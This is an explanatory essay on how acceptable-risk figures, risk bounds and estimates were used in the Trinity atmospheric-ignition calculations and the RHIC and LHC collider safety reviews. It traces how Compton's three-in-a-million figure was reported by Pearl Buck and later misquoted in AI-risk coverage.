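# Acceptable risk figures in the atmospheric ignition and particle collider catastrophe assessments, and what they imply for AI

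## What it means to name an acceptable chance of destroying the world

An acceptable risk figure is the highest probability of catastrophe at which someone thinks an activity may go ahead. Regulators routinely use such figures for hazards that could kill a handful of people, such as a leak from a nuclear waste store. The question of acceptable risk has come up seriously three times for experiments that might destroy the world. Before the Trinity test of 16 July 1945, the first explosion of an atomic bomb, physicists in the Manhattan Project (the American wartime bomb programme) calculated whether the heat could start a fusion reaction that would burn through the atmosphere. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) began collisions in the summer of 2000, two groups of physicists examined whether it could make a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter containing strange quarks that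 on some assumptions would convert the Earth into more of itself. The main worry about the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which circulated its first beams in September 2008, was that it might create a microscopic black hole.

A collider speeds two beams of particles to nearly the speed of light and steers them into each other, which concentrates a large amount of energy in a tiny volume and breaks the particles into their components. RHIC, at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, collided heavy ions such as gold in twin rings 2.4 miles around. The LHC, at CERN near Geneva, collides protons and sometimes lead nuclei at far higher energies. RHIC made its last collisions on 6 February 2026, according to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *A Smashing Success* (2026), and CERN has switched off the LHC for an upgrade. The upgraded LHC is due to start in 2030.

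All three decisions raise the question of how improbable a catastrophe must be before an experiment may proceed. The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent complained in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003) that nobody seemed ever to have examined it seriously. There were many small numbers, but they mean different things, and much of the later disagreement comes from people mistaking one kind for another. The same question now applies to artificial intelligence, where published estimates of the probability of catastrophe are thousands of times higher than the best-known figure from 1945.

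### Estimates and bounds

A risk estimate is a statement of how probable a catastrophe is. Someone who gives a risk bound argues only that the probability is no higher than a stated figure, and the true value may be far lower, or zero.

To see how a safety record puts an upper bound on risk, suppose 1,000 lorries have crossed a bridge without it collapsing. If each crossing carried a 1 in 100 chance of collapse, there would be only about a 4 in 100,000 chance of such a record, which all but rules that rate out. At 1 in 1,000, the chance would be 37 in 100, which gives little reason to reject the rate. An inspector with no other information could therefore say that the chance of collapse per crossing is at most a few in a thousand, but not that it is anywhere near that high, because a much safer bridge would have the same record.

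The collider reviews based their risk bounds on the survival of the Moon and the stars. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been causing violent collisions there for billions of years without disaster, and the reviews inferred that similar collisions in a collider are safe. This is called the cosmic-ray argument. In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) stated that they were not estimating the risk. They chose exaggeratedly weak constraints at every step so that their result would overstate the danger. Kent thought the bounds were too high to reassure anyone, but agreed that everything in the RHIC analyses was consistent with a true risk of zero.

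Kent's rule for deciding with a bound is to assume the worst the bound allows. The bound is enough on its own if you would be content to go ahead knowing that the probability was exactly equal to it. Otherwise, you need a tighter bound or some further argument.

Some safety reviews state no number of either kind. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated that nature has completed the equivalent of some 10³¹ LHC programmes since the universe began. They concluded that there is "no basis for any conceivable threat", but did not express this as a probability.

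### Low enough for what?

Two people can agree on an upper bound on a risk and still disagree about whether it is low enough, and more physics will not settle that disagreement. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues gave bounds on the strangelet risk but declined to say what upper limit would be acceptable or to weigh the probability of a disaster against its severity. They relied instead on physical arguments that they believed excluded the danger.

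In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) derived a bound of one in a trillion per year on the risk from particle accelerators and called it "reassuringly small". Kent disputed the derivation in a reply, *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*. He also objected that, even if the derivation were sound, it would be highly contentious to call a man-made risk of that size reassuring when the Earth is at stake. Calling the bound reassuring implies a judgment about how much risk is acceptable, and that judgment needs its own argument.

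The best-known number from 1945, about three in a million, started as an acceptable level of risk. In a 1959 magazine article quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, the novelist Pearl Buck wrote that the physicist Arthur Compton would have stopped the bomb project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had exceeded that figure. She reported that the calculated chance was slightly lower.

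"Acceptable" is also a weaker word than "negligible", though people often use the two interchangeably. A negligible risk is too small to be worth weighing against anything, whereas an acceptable risk may be quite large if the benefits justify it. A patient may reasonably agree to an operation that kills one patient in a hundred if the disease is worse, but no surgeon would call that risk negligible. As Kent points out, listing the benefits of an experiment can therefore show only that its risk is worth running, never that it is negligible. Compton's threshold, if he stated it, was a wartime judgement about what risk was worth running. For RHIC, by contrast, officials and commentators told the public that the risk was negligible, and by Kent's account nobody argued that the physics was worth a small chance of losing the planet. It is hard to know whether the public would have accepted such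 an argument.

### Expected deaths

The usual way to weigh a small chance of an enormous loss is to calculate expected deaths, which are the probability of the catastrophe times the number of people it would kill.

A one-in-a-million risk of death to one person amounts to an expected 0.000001 deaths, and most people run risks of that size without a thought. The same risk to all 8 billion people at once amounts to an expected 8,000 deaths, though each individual's chance of dying is still one in a million. Such figures probably sound mild because listeners compare them with private risks, such as flying or swimming in the sea.

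The 8,000 is an average over two outcomes. In 999,999 cases out of a million nobody dies, and in the remaining case everybody does. If 8 billion people each ran a separate and independent risk of one in a million, the expected toll would also be 8,000, but the actual toll would almost certainly fall between 7,700 and 8,300. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) uses expected deaths as a minimum for how bad the risk is, which avoids having to decide whether a society should treat these two situations alike. On the standard view, a gamble is exactly as bad as the certain loss of the expected number of lives, and people who are averse to risk count it as worse. Destroying the Earth would also wipe out all future generations along with the people now alive.

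The calculation can also start from a tolerable number of deaths. If *L* is the largest number of expected deaths a society would tolerate from an experiment, and *N* is the number of people the catastrophe would kill, the highest acceptable probability is *L*/*N*. Ord and colleagues used a limit of 1,000 expected deaths, purely as an illustration, and a world population of 6.5 billion, which gives about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, or one in 6.5 million. A limit of one expected death among 8 billion people gives one in 8 billion. Compton's three in a million, applied to today's population, gives 24,000 expected deaths.

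### Per collision, per year, per programme

A probability of catastrophe means little unless the reader knows whether it covers one collision, one year or the whole experiment. Dar and colleagues bounded the chance of a dangerous strangelet at 10⁻¹⁹ per collision. RHIC's designers planned about 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year for ten years, so the same bound is 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year and 2 × 10⁻⁸ for the full ten years. The ten-year figure is 200 billion times the per-collision figure, although both express the same bound.

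Dar and colleagues made an easy mistake when they took their result to mean that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. In that time it would make 10¹⁹ collisions. At a risk of 10⁻¹⁹ each, the expected number of catastrophes is one, and the chance of at least one is about 63%. Kent pointed out to them in January 2000 that their bound, if valid, showed only that destruction very early in such a run was unlikely.

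A risk bound can be compared with an acceptable figure only if both cover the same length of time. Some people involved in policy at CERN and Brookhaven discussed what came to be known as the asteroid test, the proposal that a man-made extinction risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, roughly 10⁻⁹ per year. The RHIC bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸ covers ten years, so the annual bound is 2 × 10⁻⁹, about twice the acceptable figure. Comparing the ten-year bound with the annual figure would make it look twenty times too high.

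The table gives the headline figures with their units.

| Case | Figure | Kind | Who stated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity test, ignition of the air or oceans | 3 × 10⁻⁶ for the project | Acceptable figure (with an estimate "slightly less") | Arthur Compton, according to Pearl Buck |
| RHIC, strangelets | 2 × 10⁻⁸ over ten years | Bound | Dar and colleagues |
| RHIC, strangelets | From 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 1 over ten years, depending on the assumptions | Bound | Jaffe and colleagues |
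| Particle accelerators in general | 10⁻¹² per year | Bound | Tegmark and Bostrom |
| LHC, all scenarios | No number | Verbal conclusion | Ellis and colleagues |
| Any man-made extinction risk (asteroid test) | About 10⁻⁹ per year | Acceptable figure | People at CERN and Brookhaven, according to Kent |
| Global catastrophe from an experiment | Well below 10⁻¹⁵ per year | Acceptable figure | Kent |

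The only estimate here is Compton's "slightly less", and it is second-hand. The range given by Jaffe and colleagues extends to a probability of 1, so it sets no upper limit on the risk. The figure of 1 comes from their most demanding case, which counts only collisions of very heavy nuclei at full RHIC energy as evidence.

### Chance and the laws of physics

Multiplying a risk by the number of collisions treats each collision as an independent chance of disaster, like a spin of a roulette wheel. But much of the uncertainty in these cases is about fixed facts of nature, such as whether a stable, negatively charged strangelet can exist. If the laws of physics forbid one, RHIC could have run forever without this danger. A probability attached to that question measures how little physicists know, and it doesn't add up over repeated collisions as independent risks would.

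A recent survey shows how hard such probabilities can be to interpret. In *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025) asked specialists how likely it is that the vacuum, the state of empty space, is only metastable. If it is, empty space could in principle drop into a lower-energy state, and the change would spread at close to the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Of the 105 researchers they identified, 20 answered. The average answer was 45.6%, but hardly anyone thought the probability was close to that. Seven respondents gave between 70% and 95%, mostly because the Standard Model, the current theory of particles and forces, predicts metastability at the measured values of its parameters. Seven gave 10% or less, many because they doubt that the theory holds at such extreme energies. The other six answered 50%,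 often explaining that they meant "agnostic" rather than a literal probability.

The survey had too few replies to represent the field, and Stone and colleagues stress that it has no bearing on the safety of existing or planned colliders. But it does show that people can give the same percentage for very different reasons. One person might say "50%" after watching a coin land a thousand times, while another might say it because they think the question is unanswerable. Averaging their answers hides this difference.

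Bounds have the same problem, because each one assumes some physics. Jaffe and colleagues conceded that no limit is possible if a critic may assume arbitrarily bad physics. Ord and colleagues argued more generally that such assessments leave out the chance that the argument contains an error. On their account, a report that calls a disaster impossible shows only that it is impossible if the report's reasoning is right.

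Hans Bethe, who headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the war, refused to assign atmospheric ignition a probability. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible," he wrote in the 1970s, in answer to a critic who had revived Compton's figure. The test could not show which of them was right, because the atmosphere would almost certainly have survived even if the true risk had been Compton's three in a million. The case for Bethe's zero therefore has to rest on the calculation.

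## The calculation that a nuclear bomb could not ignite the atmosphere

Bethe had been certain since July 1942, three years before the Trinity test. Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the Los Alamos laboratory, had called a small group of theoretical physicists to Berkeley to judge whether an atomic bomb would work. Such a bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei such as uranium. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (Chadwick, Hale and colleagues, 2023) gives the traditional account that the group settled that question quickly and spent the rest of the meeting on the hydrogen bomb. That weapon would use a fission bomb to heat deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, until its nuclei fused and released more energy.

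Edward Teller, the idea's main champion, saw that the same reasoning might apply to air. Bethe told the story in a 1991 interview, which Horgan published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Teller came into the office one day and asked what would happen if an atomic bomb went off in the air, since two nitrogen nuclei can also fuse and release a lot of energy. Oppenheimer thought this a terrible possibility and took the train east to consult his superior, Arthur Compton. (In the 2023 film *Oppenheimer* he takes the problem to Albert Einstein instead. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, think such a meeting unlikely, because Einstein knew little about nuclear reactions.)

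Part of the alarm came from a mistake. According to *Manhattan District History*, the official account of wartime Los Alamos (Hawkins, 1961), Teller's first rough calculations left out the energy that hot matter loses by giving off radiation. The rate of this loss rises steeply with temperature. With the loss left out, the calculations implied that a fission bomb would easily ignite deuterium and would also ignite the light elements in the Earth's crust.

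Bethe looked at a different part of the problem, the repulsion between nitrogen nuclei. Each nucleus carries seven positive charges, so two of them repel each other strongly, and they can fuse only if they touch. Bethe found this "just incredibly unlikely" at the temperatures a bomb would produce. By his account, Teller was soon convinced, and so was Oppenheimer when he got back. This seems to have been the usual pattern at Berkeley. Robert Serber, another physicist there, recalled that Teller arrived each morning with a bright idea and that Bethe had disproved it by the next day (Fitzpatrick 1999, *Igniting the Light Elements*).

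There were now two separate reasons to think the air would not ignite. Nitrogen nuclei would hardly ever fuse, and if they did, the hot air would radiate its energy away.

### Gains and losses of energy

The fullest surviving version of the argument is *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, a secret Los Alamos report of 14 August 1946 that historians usually cite as LA-602. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote it. Konopinski had been at the Berkeley meeting. Wiescher and Langanke call him Teller's graduate student, but Chadwick and colleagues say his thesis adviser was George Uhlenbeck of the University of Michigan and that Konopinski later held a fellowship under Bethe.

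Fusion can spread through the air only if each newly heated region gains energy from fusion faster than it loses it. The three physicists divided the rate of loss by the rate of gain and called the result the safety factor. If it is above 1, the reaction dies out. Where the facts were uncertain, they chose the more dangerous assumption, so the true safety factor should be higher than the one they calculated.

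Air is mostly nitrogen-14. The other gases in it have more stable nuclei, which would yield comparatively little energy. Two nitrogen-14 nuclei can fuse into magnesium-24 and a helium nucleus, also called an alpha particle, releasing 17.7 MeV. An MeV, or million electronvolts, is a unit of energy suited to single nuclei. Physicists also use it for temperature, with 1 MeV corresponding to about 11.6 billion degrees. Some pairs of nuclei would fuse in other ways and release less, but "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" assumes that every reaction releases the full 17.7 MeV. It also considers nitrogen fusing with hydrogen, because a bomb exploded over the sea would throw up clouds of steam, and finds that this could not add much.

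How often nuclei fuse depends on the cross-section, which is the target area that one nucleus presents to another. Nobody had measured it for nitrogen. The calculation used 2 barns, where a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres. This is roughly the geometric size of the target, so using it assumes that any two nuclei that touch will fuse.

They did the calculation in two ways. One version included the electrical repulsion between nuclei, which Bethe had relied on. A pair of nuclei needs about 8.5 MeV between them to overcome this repulsion outright. With less energy, they can fuse only by quantum tunnelling, which becomes very rare at low energies. The other version ignored the repulsion and used the full 2 barns at every speed. It therefore set aside Bethe's 1942 argument and tested whether energy loss through radiation alone would stop the reaction.

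In that second version, the heating rate for each nitrogen nucleus is

½ × *n* × *σ* × *v* × *Q*

Here *n* is the number of nitrogen nuclei per cubic centimetre (4 × 10¹⁹), *σ* is the cross-section (2 × 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres) and *Q* is the energy per reaction (17.7 MeV). The factor of ½ is included because two nuclei share each reaction. The average speed *v* at which nuclei approach each other is about 5.9 × 10⁸ × √*T* centimetres per second, where *T* is the temperature in MeV. Multiplying these together shows that each nucleus would gain about 0.42 million × √*T* MeV per second, or about 1.3 million MeV per second at a temperature of 10 MeV.

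The hot region loses energy through its electrons. At these temperatures they have come loose from their atoms, and they pick up energy from the nuclei in collisions. Whenever an electron swerves past a nucleus, it gives off an X-ray. Air lets these X-rays through, so their energy leaves the region. *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* argues that even a region large enough to trap the X-rays would not stay hot, because filling it with radiation at that temperature would take many powers of ten more energy than fusion could supply.

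At the lowest temperatures considered, the air loses energy thousands of times faster than fusion supplies it. This ratio of loss to gain, the safety factor, shrinks as the air gets hotter, because more nuclei can overcome their repulsion while the electrons stay much cooler than the nuclei. It falls to about 1.6 just above 10 MeV, or roughly 116 billion degrees. At that temperature, each nucleus would gain 1.3 million MeV per second from fusion and lose about 2.1 million through X-rays. The air would lose its heat within tens of microseconds.

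### Heating enough air

The reaction in a small pocket of air at 10 MeV would stop even if the air emitted no X-rays, because the alpha particles would escape before giving up their energy. They would travel about 57 metres in air that hot, so a bomb would have to heat a sphere at least 57 metres in radius to keep the reaction going. That sphere contains nearly 1,000 tonnes of air.

The sphere holds about 4 × 10³¹ nuclei. At a temperature of 10 MeV, each has an average energy of 15 MeV, so heating the nuclei alone takes 6 × 10³² MeV. One kilogram of plutonium releases about 4.5 × 10²⁶ MeV if every nucleus in it splits. The bomb would have to fission about 1.3 million kilograms of plutonium, even if all its energy went into the nuclei of the air and none into the electrons.

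Trinity exploded with the force of about 20,000 tons of TNT. Hawkins's figures imply that a kilogram of uranium releases the equivalent of about 17,000 tons if it fissions completely. Plutonium is similar, so little more than one kilogram fissioned at Trinity. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller estimated that at most about 1% of a fission bomb's energy could heat the air in this way. On that basis, Trinity fell short of igniting the atmosphere by a factor of about 100 million.

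The volume argument is weaker than it looks for hydrogen bombs, which are much more powerful. Two nitrogen nuclei can also fuse into oxygen and carbon, the reaction Bethe remembered Teller describing. These products carry more charge than alpha particles and stop sooner, so a sphere only 7 metres in radius would be enough. That cuts the energy needed for the nuclei by a factor of about 540, to roughly 40 megatons of TNT. The largest bomb ever tested, the Soviet Tsar Bomba of 1961, released 50 megatons.

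But the bomb would have to deliver that energy to one small ball of air and heat it to over 100 billion degrees. Physicists at the time expected deuterium to ignite at about 400 million degrees. The reaction also releases less energy, about 10.5 MeV instead of 17.7, which on the same assumptions raises the safety factor from 1.6 to about 2.7. Even if a bomb heated the ball that much, the reaction would not sustain itself.

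If the burning did somehow spread, the hot air would also start losing energy in another way. X-rays escape from a small ball of hot air without hitting much. In a larger one, many of them would strike hot electrons on the way out and carry off some of the electrons' energy, a process called inverse Compton scattering. The paper calculates that this would quench the reaction within a few hundred metres, a short distance compared with the depth of the atmosphere.

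Fitzpatrick recounts that Teller had overlooked this effect in his original hydrogen bomb calculations, and that in February 1944 he had to explain to the Los Alamos governing board how badly it would cool the deuterium. The cooling was a severe setback for the weapon, but it also made the atmosphere harder to ignite.

### How thin the margin was

The safety factor of 1.6 applies to a temperature that no bomb could produce in the air. The calculation uses a deliberately overestimated cross-section and leaves out inverse Compton scattering. At realistic temperatures the margin is enormous, so 1.6 does not mean that Trinity came within 60% of disaster.

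Of the inputs, the cross-section deserves the most suspicion, because theorists had just been badly wrong about another one. In 1943, researchers at Purdue University measured the fusion of deuterium with tritium, a still heavier form of hydrogen, and the result was so large that Bethe at first refused to believe it. Measurements at Los Alamos in 1945 and 1946 showed that this reaction was a hundred times more likely than the fusion of two deuterium nuclei, as Chadwick and colleagues describe. The cause was a resonance, an energy at which the two nuclei combine unusually readily. A similar underestimate of the nitrogen cross-section would have far exceeded a safety factor of 1.6.

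At 10 MeV, a resonance could not have made the cross-section for two nitrogen nuclei much larger than the nuclei themselves. In quantum mechanics a moving nucleus behaves like a wave, and a resonance can have that effect only if the wavelength is long compared with the size of the nuclei. The wavelength is long enough for deuterium and tritium at low energies, but for two nitrogen nuclei meeting at 10 MeV it is several times shorter than the distance between their centres when they touch. A single resonance could then add only a fraction of a barn to the cross-section, so the assumed 2 barns was a sensible ceiling even though nobody had measured the reaction.

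According to the report's abstract, as quoted by Inside Science, Compton scattering "will make a chain reaction in air impossible" even with bombs of more than 1,000 cubic metres. Wiescher and Langanke nevertheless read the abstract as leaving open a danger from more powerful bombs. They quote the preceding sentence, which states that only bombs far larger than those under consideration could reach the dangerous temperatures.

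Their closing page is more cautious. The quenching calculation assumed that the burning would advance as a simple flat front, and they conceded a remote chance that "some other less simple mode of burning" might keep itself going. They also warned that a reaction that stopped after a few hundred metres could still cause worldwide harm through ground shock and radioactive fallout. They considered it "unreasonable to expect" that nitrogen fusion could spread, but they called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

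These caveats are hard to reconcile with the word "impossible" in the abstract. The authors probably trusted the calculation but were less sure that they had thought of everything. According to Wiescher and Langanke, the calculation missed at least one reaction that took place on a large scale. Neutrons from nuclear tests turned nitrogen in the air into carbon-14, doubling the proportion of carbon-14 in the atmosphere by the 1960s. This omission made no difference to the ignition question, but another missed reaction made the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test of 1954 far more powerful than its designers had predicted.

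### What physicists had calculated before Trinity

LA-602 came out thirteen months after the Trinity test, though popular accounts often present it as the calculation that cleared the test. The people who decided to go ahead in July 1945 cannot have read the report, but they may well have had an earlier version of its argument.

The best evidence for a calculation earlier than LA-602 comes from Hawkins, who wrote that physicists gave the matter "the most careful attention" early in the project. They assumed that only the most energetic reactions would occur and that cross-sections had the highest values theoretically possible. At a temperature of 3 MeV, the reaction still failed to sustain itself by a factor of 60. That temperature was about a hundred times the starting temperature of burning deuterium, and the gap was larger still for a fission bomb. Hawkins dated his preface 6 August 1946,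 eight days before the date on LA-602, and the factor of 60 does not match the headline figure in that report, so he was probably describing separate, earlier work.

Hawkins also argued that if ordinary matter could burn in this way, the universe would not look as stable as it does. Physicists later used a similar argument, based on cosmic rays, for colliders. Hawkins admitted a gap in his argument, since nobody yet understood what made some stars explode, although most people thought the cause was gravity and not nuclear reactions.

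Konopinski and Teller reportedly wrote a paper on atmospheric ignition in 1943. Historians know it only from references in other documents, so nobody can say how closely it resembled LA-602. If Teller grasped the importance of inverse Compton scattering only in early 1944, the paper probably did not fully account for that effect. In his interview with Horgan, almost half a century after the test, Bethe remembered Konopinski producing "one or two very good papers" and insisted that the answer had been absolutely clear beforehand.

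Teller agreed with Bethe that ignition would not happen, but he acknowledged that they had known less at the Trinity test in July 1945 than they did a few months later. On 31 October 1945 he wrote to the physicist Enrico Fermi that there was "not the remotest possibility" of a hydrogen bomb igniting the atmosphere. He added that in his opinion the risk had been greater at Trinity, because the conclusions had then depended on "longer extrapolations from known facts". Teller was promoting the hydrogen bomb, which gave him a motive to make it look safe by comparison. The remark is still striking, because he was the first to raise the danger and later signed the report dismissing it.

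At the test site, Fermi offered to take bets on whether the bomb would set the atmosphere on fire. By Bethe's account, Fermi did not believe it could and was trying to relieve the tension, and a few people may have accepted the bet. Bethe worried only that the bomb might fizzle, because he had helped design the device that started its chain reaction. James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire because the flash was so much brighter and longer than he expected. People around him had joked about that possibility a few minutes earlier.

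### Water, bigger bombs and later measurements

The question came up again in early 1946, when the US Navy was planning to explode atomic bombs among ships at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, including one under water. Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist who won the Nobel Prize later that year, wrote to Bethe about the danger of a fusion reaction in the sea. Bridgman specialized in high-pressure physics and admitted that he knew little about nuclei. He objected that nobody can foresee everything that might happen in new territory, and that the case for running "even the slightest risk of such a colossal catastrophe" looked very weak to an outsider. He also thought that if the public later learned that physicists had relied on flimsy evidence, the backlash might end scientific freedom.

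Bethe (1946) answered such worries in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that March. Much of a bomb's material, such as its casing and firing mechanism, does not fission, and heating it uses up energy. The surrounding air or water therefore reaches only about 1 million degrees, compared with about 20 million at the centre of an ordinary star. Even in the Sun, hydrogen nuclei fuse so slowly that the fuel lasts for billions of years, and an explosion would need a reaction at least 10¹⁷ times faster.

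Some scientists had asked Bethe why stars can burn when water cannot. He explained that a star is so large that its radiation takes a very long time to escape, which keeps the centre hot. A bomb heats only a small volume of water, and radiation quickly carries the heat away. At 20 million degrees, the heat lost to radiation would exceed the energy from the most likely reactions by a factor of at least 10²⁶. The factor in LA-602 is only 1.6, mostly because it applies to air thousands of times hotter than the centre of the Sun.

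Bethe also considered an unknown resonance. Even the strongest one that theory allows left the result many powers of ten short of a chain reaction. He gave the comparison with stars less weight, because estimates of their internal temperatures also depend on theory. His conclusion covered every bomb built or designed so far, and he said that any improved bomb would need its own detailed study before a test. Bridgman had asked for assurance against effects that nobody had imagined, which no calculation could give. Bethe replied that the energies involved were lower than those physicists routinely studied in the laboratory, so an explosion in the sea would not really create unfamiliar conditions. The underwater test went ahead on 25 July 1946, about three weeks before the date on LA-602.

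The experiments that Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had asked for began in the early 1950s. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee built an accelerator to measure how readily nitrogen fuses with nitrogen and oxygen with oxygen. Alexander Zucker, one of the experimenters, later recalled that for security reasons nobody told them directly why the data mattered. Wiescher and Langanke report that the measured probability of fusion, or cross-section, was smaller than LA-602 had assumed. The safety factor is inversely proportional to the cross-section, so halving the cross-section would raise it from 1.6 to 3.2.

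These measurements are better evidence than the harmless outcome of later tests such as the Tsar Bomba, which Wiescher and Langanke also cite. A measured cross-section can be used directly in the calculation, but surviving a test, whether Trinity or a later one, is little evidence of how large the safety margin was.

The worry resurfaced in 1975, when the radiation physicist H. C. Dudley published "The Ultimate Catastrophe" in the *Bulletin* and urged someone to redo the calculations on a modern computer. Bethe replied scornfully. Weaver and Wood, two physicists at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory in California, nevertheless returned to the problem, perhaps because of Dudley. Their 1979 paper, *Necessary conditions for the initiation and propagation of nuclear-detonation waves*, examined both the case in which radiation escapes from the hot gas, as in LA-602, and the case in which gas and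 radiation reach similar temperatures. They concluded that neither the atmosphere nor the oceans could sustain a spreading nuclear detonation "under any circumstances".

They also calculated that a planet's oceans could burn only if the water contained about twenty times as much deuterium as Earth's seawater, or one atom for every 300 of hydrogen instead of one for every 6,000. Igniting it would then take an explosion of about 20 million megatons, 400,000 times the yield of the Tsar Bomba.

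## The three-in-a-million figure attributed to Arthur Compton

None of the ignition calculations produced a probability. The physicists called a runaway reaction "unreasonable to expect" or impossible. The best-known figure, three in a million, comes from a magazine interview that Arthur Compton gave almost fourteen years after the Trinity test.

Compton, a Nobel laureate in physics, ran the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago. When Teller's idea alarmed Oppenheimer, Compton was on holiday at a lakeside house in Michigan. Oppenheimer took the train there and explained the danger beside the lake, where nobody could overhear. They decided to keep working on the bomb because they feared Germany would build one first. They also decided to have the theorists work out whether it could set off the hydrogen in the sea or the nitrogen in the air.

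In Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Philip Ball dates the visit to July 1943 and says Oppenheimer travelled from Los Alamos. Bethe, who attended the Berkeley meetings, placed the visit during them, in 1942, before the Los Alamos laboratory existed. Ball's own article also puts the bombing of Hiroshima three years after the scare, so 1942 is almost certainly right. If Compton set a limit on the risk at the lake, he did so before anyone had made a detailed calculation.

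Compton described the meeting in his memoir, *Atomic Quest* (1956). He wrote that atomic bombs must never be made unless the theorists reached a firm conclusion that the bombs could not explode the air or the sea. He attached no number to this condition.

### What Pearl Buck reported

Buck, who had won the Nobel Prize in Literature, published "The Bomb – The End of the World?" on 8 March 1959 in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. She quotes Compton explaining the danger to her. In her account, he agreed when she remarked that the Earth would be vaporised, and said that even "the slavery of the Nazis" was preferable to a risk of ending mankind. Ball points out that many of these quotations repeat *Atomic Quest* almost word for word, and he wonders how much of the interview really took place.

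The number appears near the end of the article, outside quotation marks. Buck wrote that Compton would not have gone ahead if calculation had proved the chance of vaporising the Earth to be "more than approximately three in one million". She added, "Calculation proved the figures slightly less", but did not say who had done this calculation or when.

Pearl Buck's first sentence gives the highest risk Compton would accept, and her second gives an estimate of the actual risk. Compton could have set that limit even if nobody had ever calculated the risk.

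Buck's version also reverses the burden of proof. In the memoir, the project had to stop unless the theorists could show that the bomb was safe, whereas in her article it could continue unless they proved that the danger exceeded a certain level. Because the calculation was so uncertain, the two rules could easily have led to opposite decisions.

Kent could find no controversy over the article. The public already knew the general idea. Bethe had written in March 1946 of "much public discussion" about whether bombs could ignite the atmosphere. Buck added that a leader of the project had taken the danger seriously and put a number on it.

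### Dudley's revival and Bethe's reply

The number reached a more technical audience in November 1975, when H. C. Dudley, a professor of radiation physics at the University of Illinois Medical Center, cited it in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He described a chain reaction that would burn the nitrogen in the air and the hydrogen in the oceans and melt the planet to its core. Dudley copied the figure correctly but presented it as a probability of slightly less than three parts in a million. He left out that it was a threshold, so it looked like the finding of the Manhattan Project's physicists.

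Bethe answered in 1976 that the claim was "nonsense" and that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. Bethe shared Dudley's opposition to nuclear war, but he thought there were enough good reasons to oppose it without adding a false one.

The US government also asked the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory for its view. Roger Batzel, the laboratory's director, replied in a letter of 23 December 1975, *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe*. His staff had simulated a 375-megaton burst in the air, using fusion rates deliberately set far too high. The reactions died out after adding less than 2.5% to the energy of the burst. They also died out in a second simulation, of a 500-megaton burst in a sea with more than 100 times the real concentration of deuterium. Batzel called a self-sustaining reaction in the air or the sea "completely impossible". He gave no probability and did not mention Compton's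 figure.

Dudley accepted some of the criticism in a second letter to the *Bulletin* but raised other possibilities, including the fusion of ordinary hydrogen in the ocean. The *Bulletin*'s editor, Bernard Feld, then closed the correspondence. According to Inside Science, Feld joked that another reply from Bethe might set off "a chain reaction which we could probably not contain". He added that ordinary hydrogen would need temperatures and pressures like those inside the Sun to fuse.

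### From three in a million to one in three million

Many later accounts get the number wrong. In a note to the 2015 version of his Bethe interview, Horgan gave the odds as slightly less than "one in three million", and he repeated this in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (Horgan, 2023). The same wrong figure spread through the press in 2025, when the physicist Max Tegmark named a measure of AI risk after Compton. It appears in PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* and on the Ukrainian site dev.ua, which took it from *The Guardian*.

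Three in a million is one in 333,333. Misquoting it as one in three million makes the Manhattan Project look nine times more cautious than it does in Buck's article.

The 2025 reports contain a second error, which probably matters more. According to dev.ua, Compton himself "calculated" the probability, and according to PC Gamer, he approved the test after declaring how likely the disaster was. Buck never wrote that Compton did the calculations, and Bethe told Horgan that Compton had not seen them. Like Dudley, the reports leave out the limit and present only a calculated risk. A reader would naturally conclude that physicists in 1945 knew how to compute the probability of destroying the world, and that the builders of other dangerous technologies could do the same.

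### Whether anyone calculated it

LA-602, the 1946 report on ignition, does not contain the figure. Kent found nothing in it resembling an estimate of the risk, nor any result from which a reader could derive one. It is hard to see how there could be, because the report's safety factor is a ratio of two rates, as is the factor of 60 that Hawkins gave for the earlier calculations. To turn a factor of 60 into a probability, a physicist would have to estimate the chance that the true fusion rate was 60 times higher than the highest value theory seemed to allow, or that the calculation had left out something equally important. Three in a million would be a remarkably precise figure for such an estimate, which would have been a guess about how reliable nuclear theory was in the 1940s.

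The phrase "slightly less" is also suspicious. It would have been quite a coincidence if Compton had set a limit in advance and a calculation of something so uncertain had then come out just below it. Perhaps Compton had one number in mind, and it became two when the story was told.

In April 2000 Kent tried to settle the matter by asking Bethe, then aged 93, through the physicist Kurt Gottfried. Bethe thought LA-602 was definitive and allowed no meaningful statement about probabilities, because a bomb could not plausibly create the necessary conditions. He suggested that Compton had made up the figure "off the top of his head" and called it "far, far too large".

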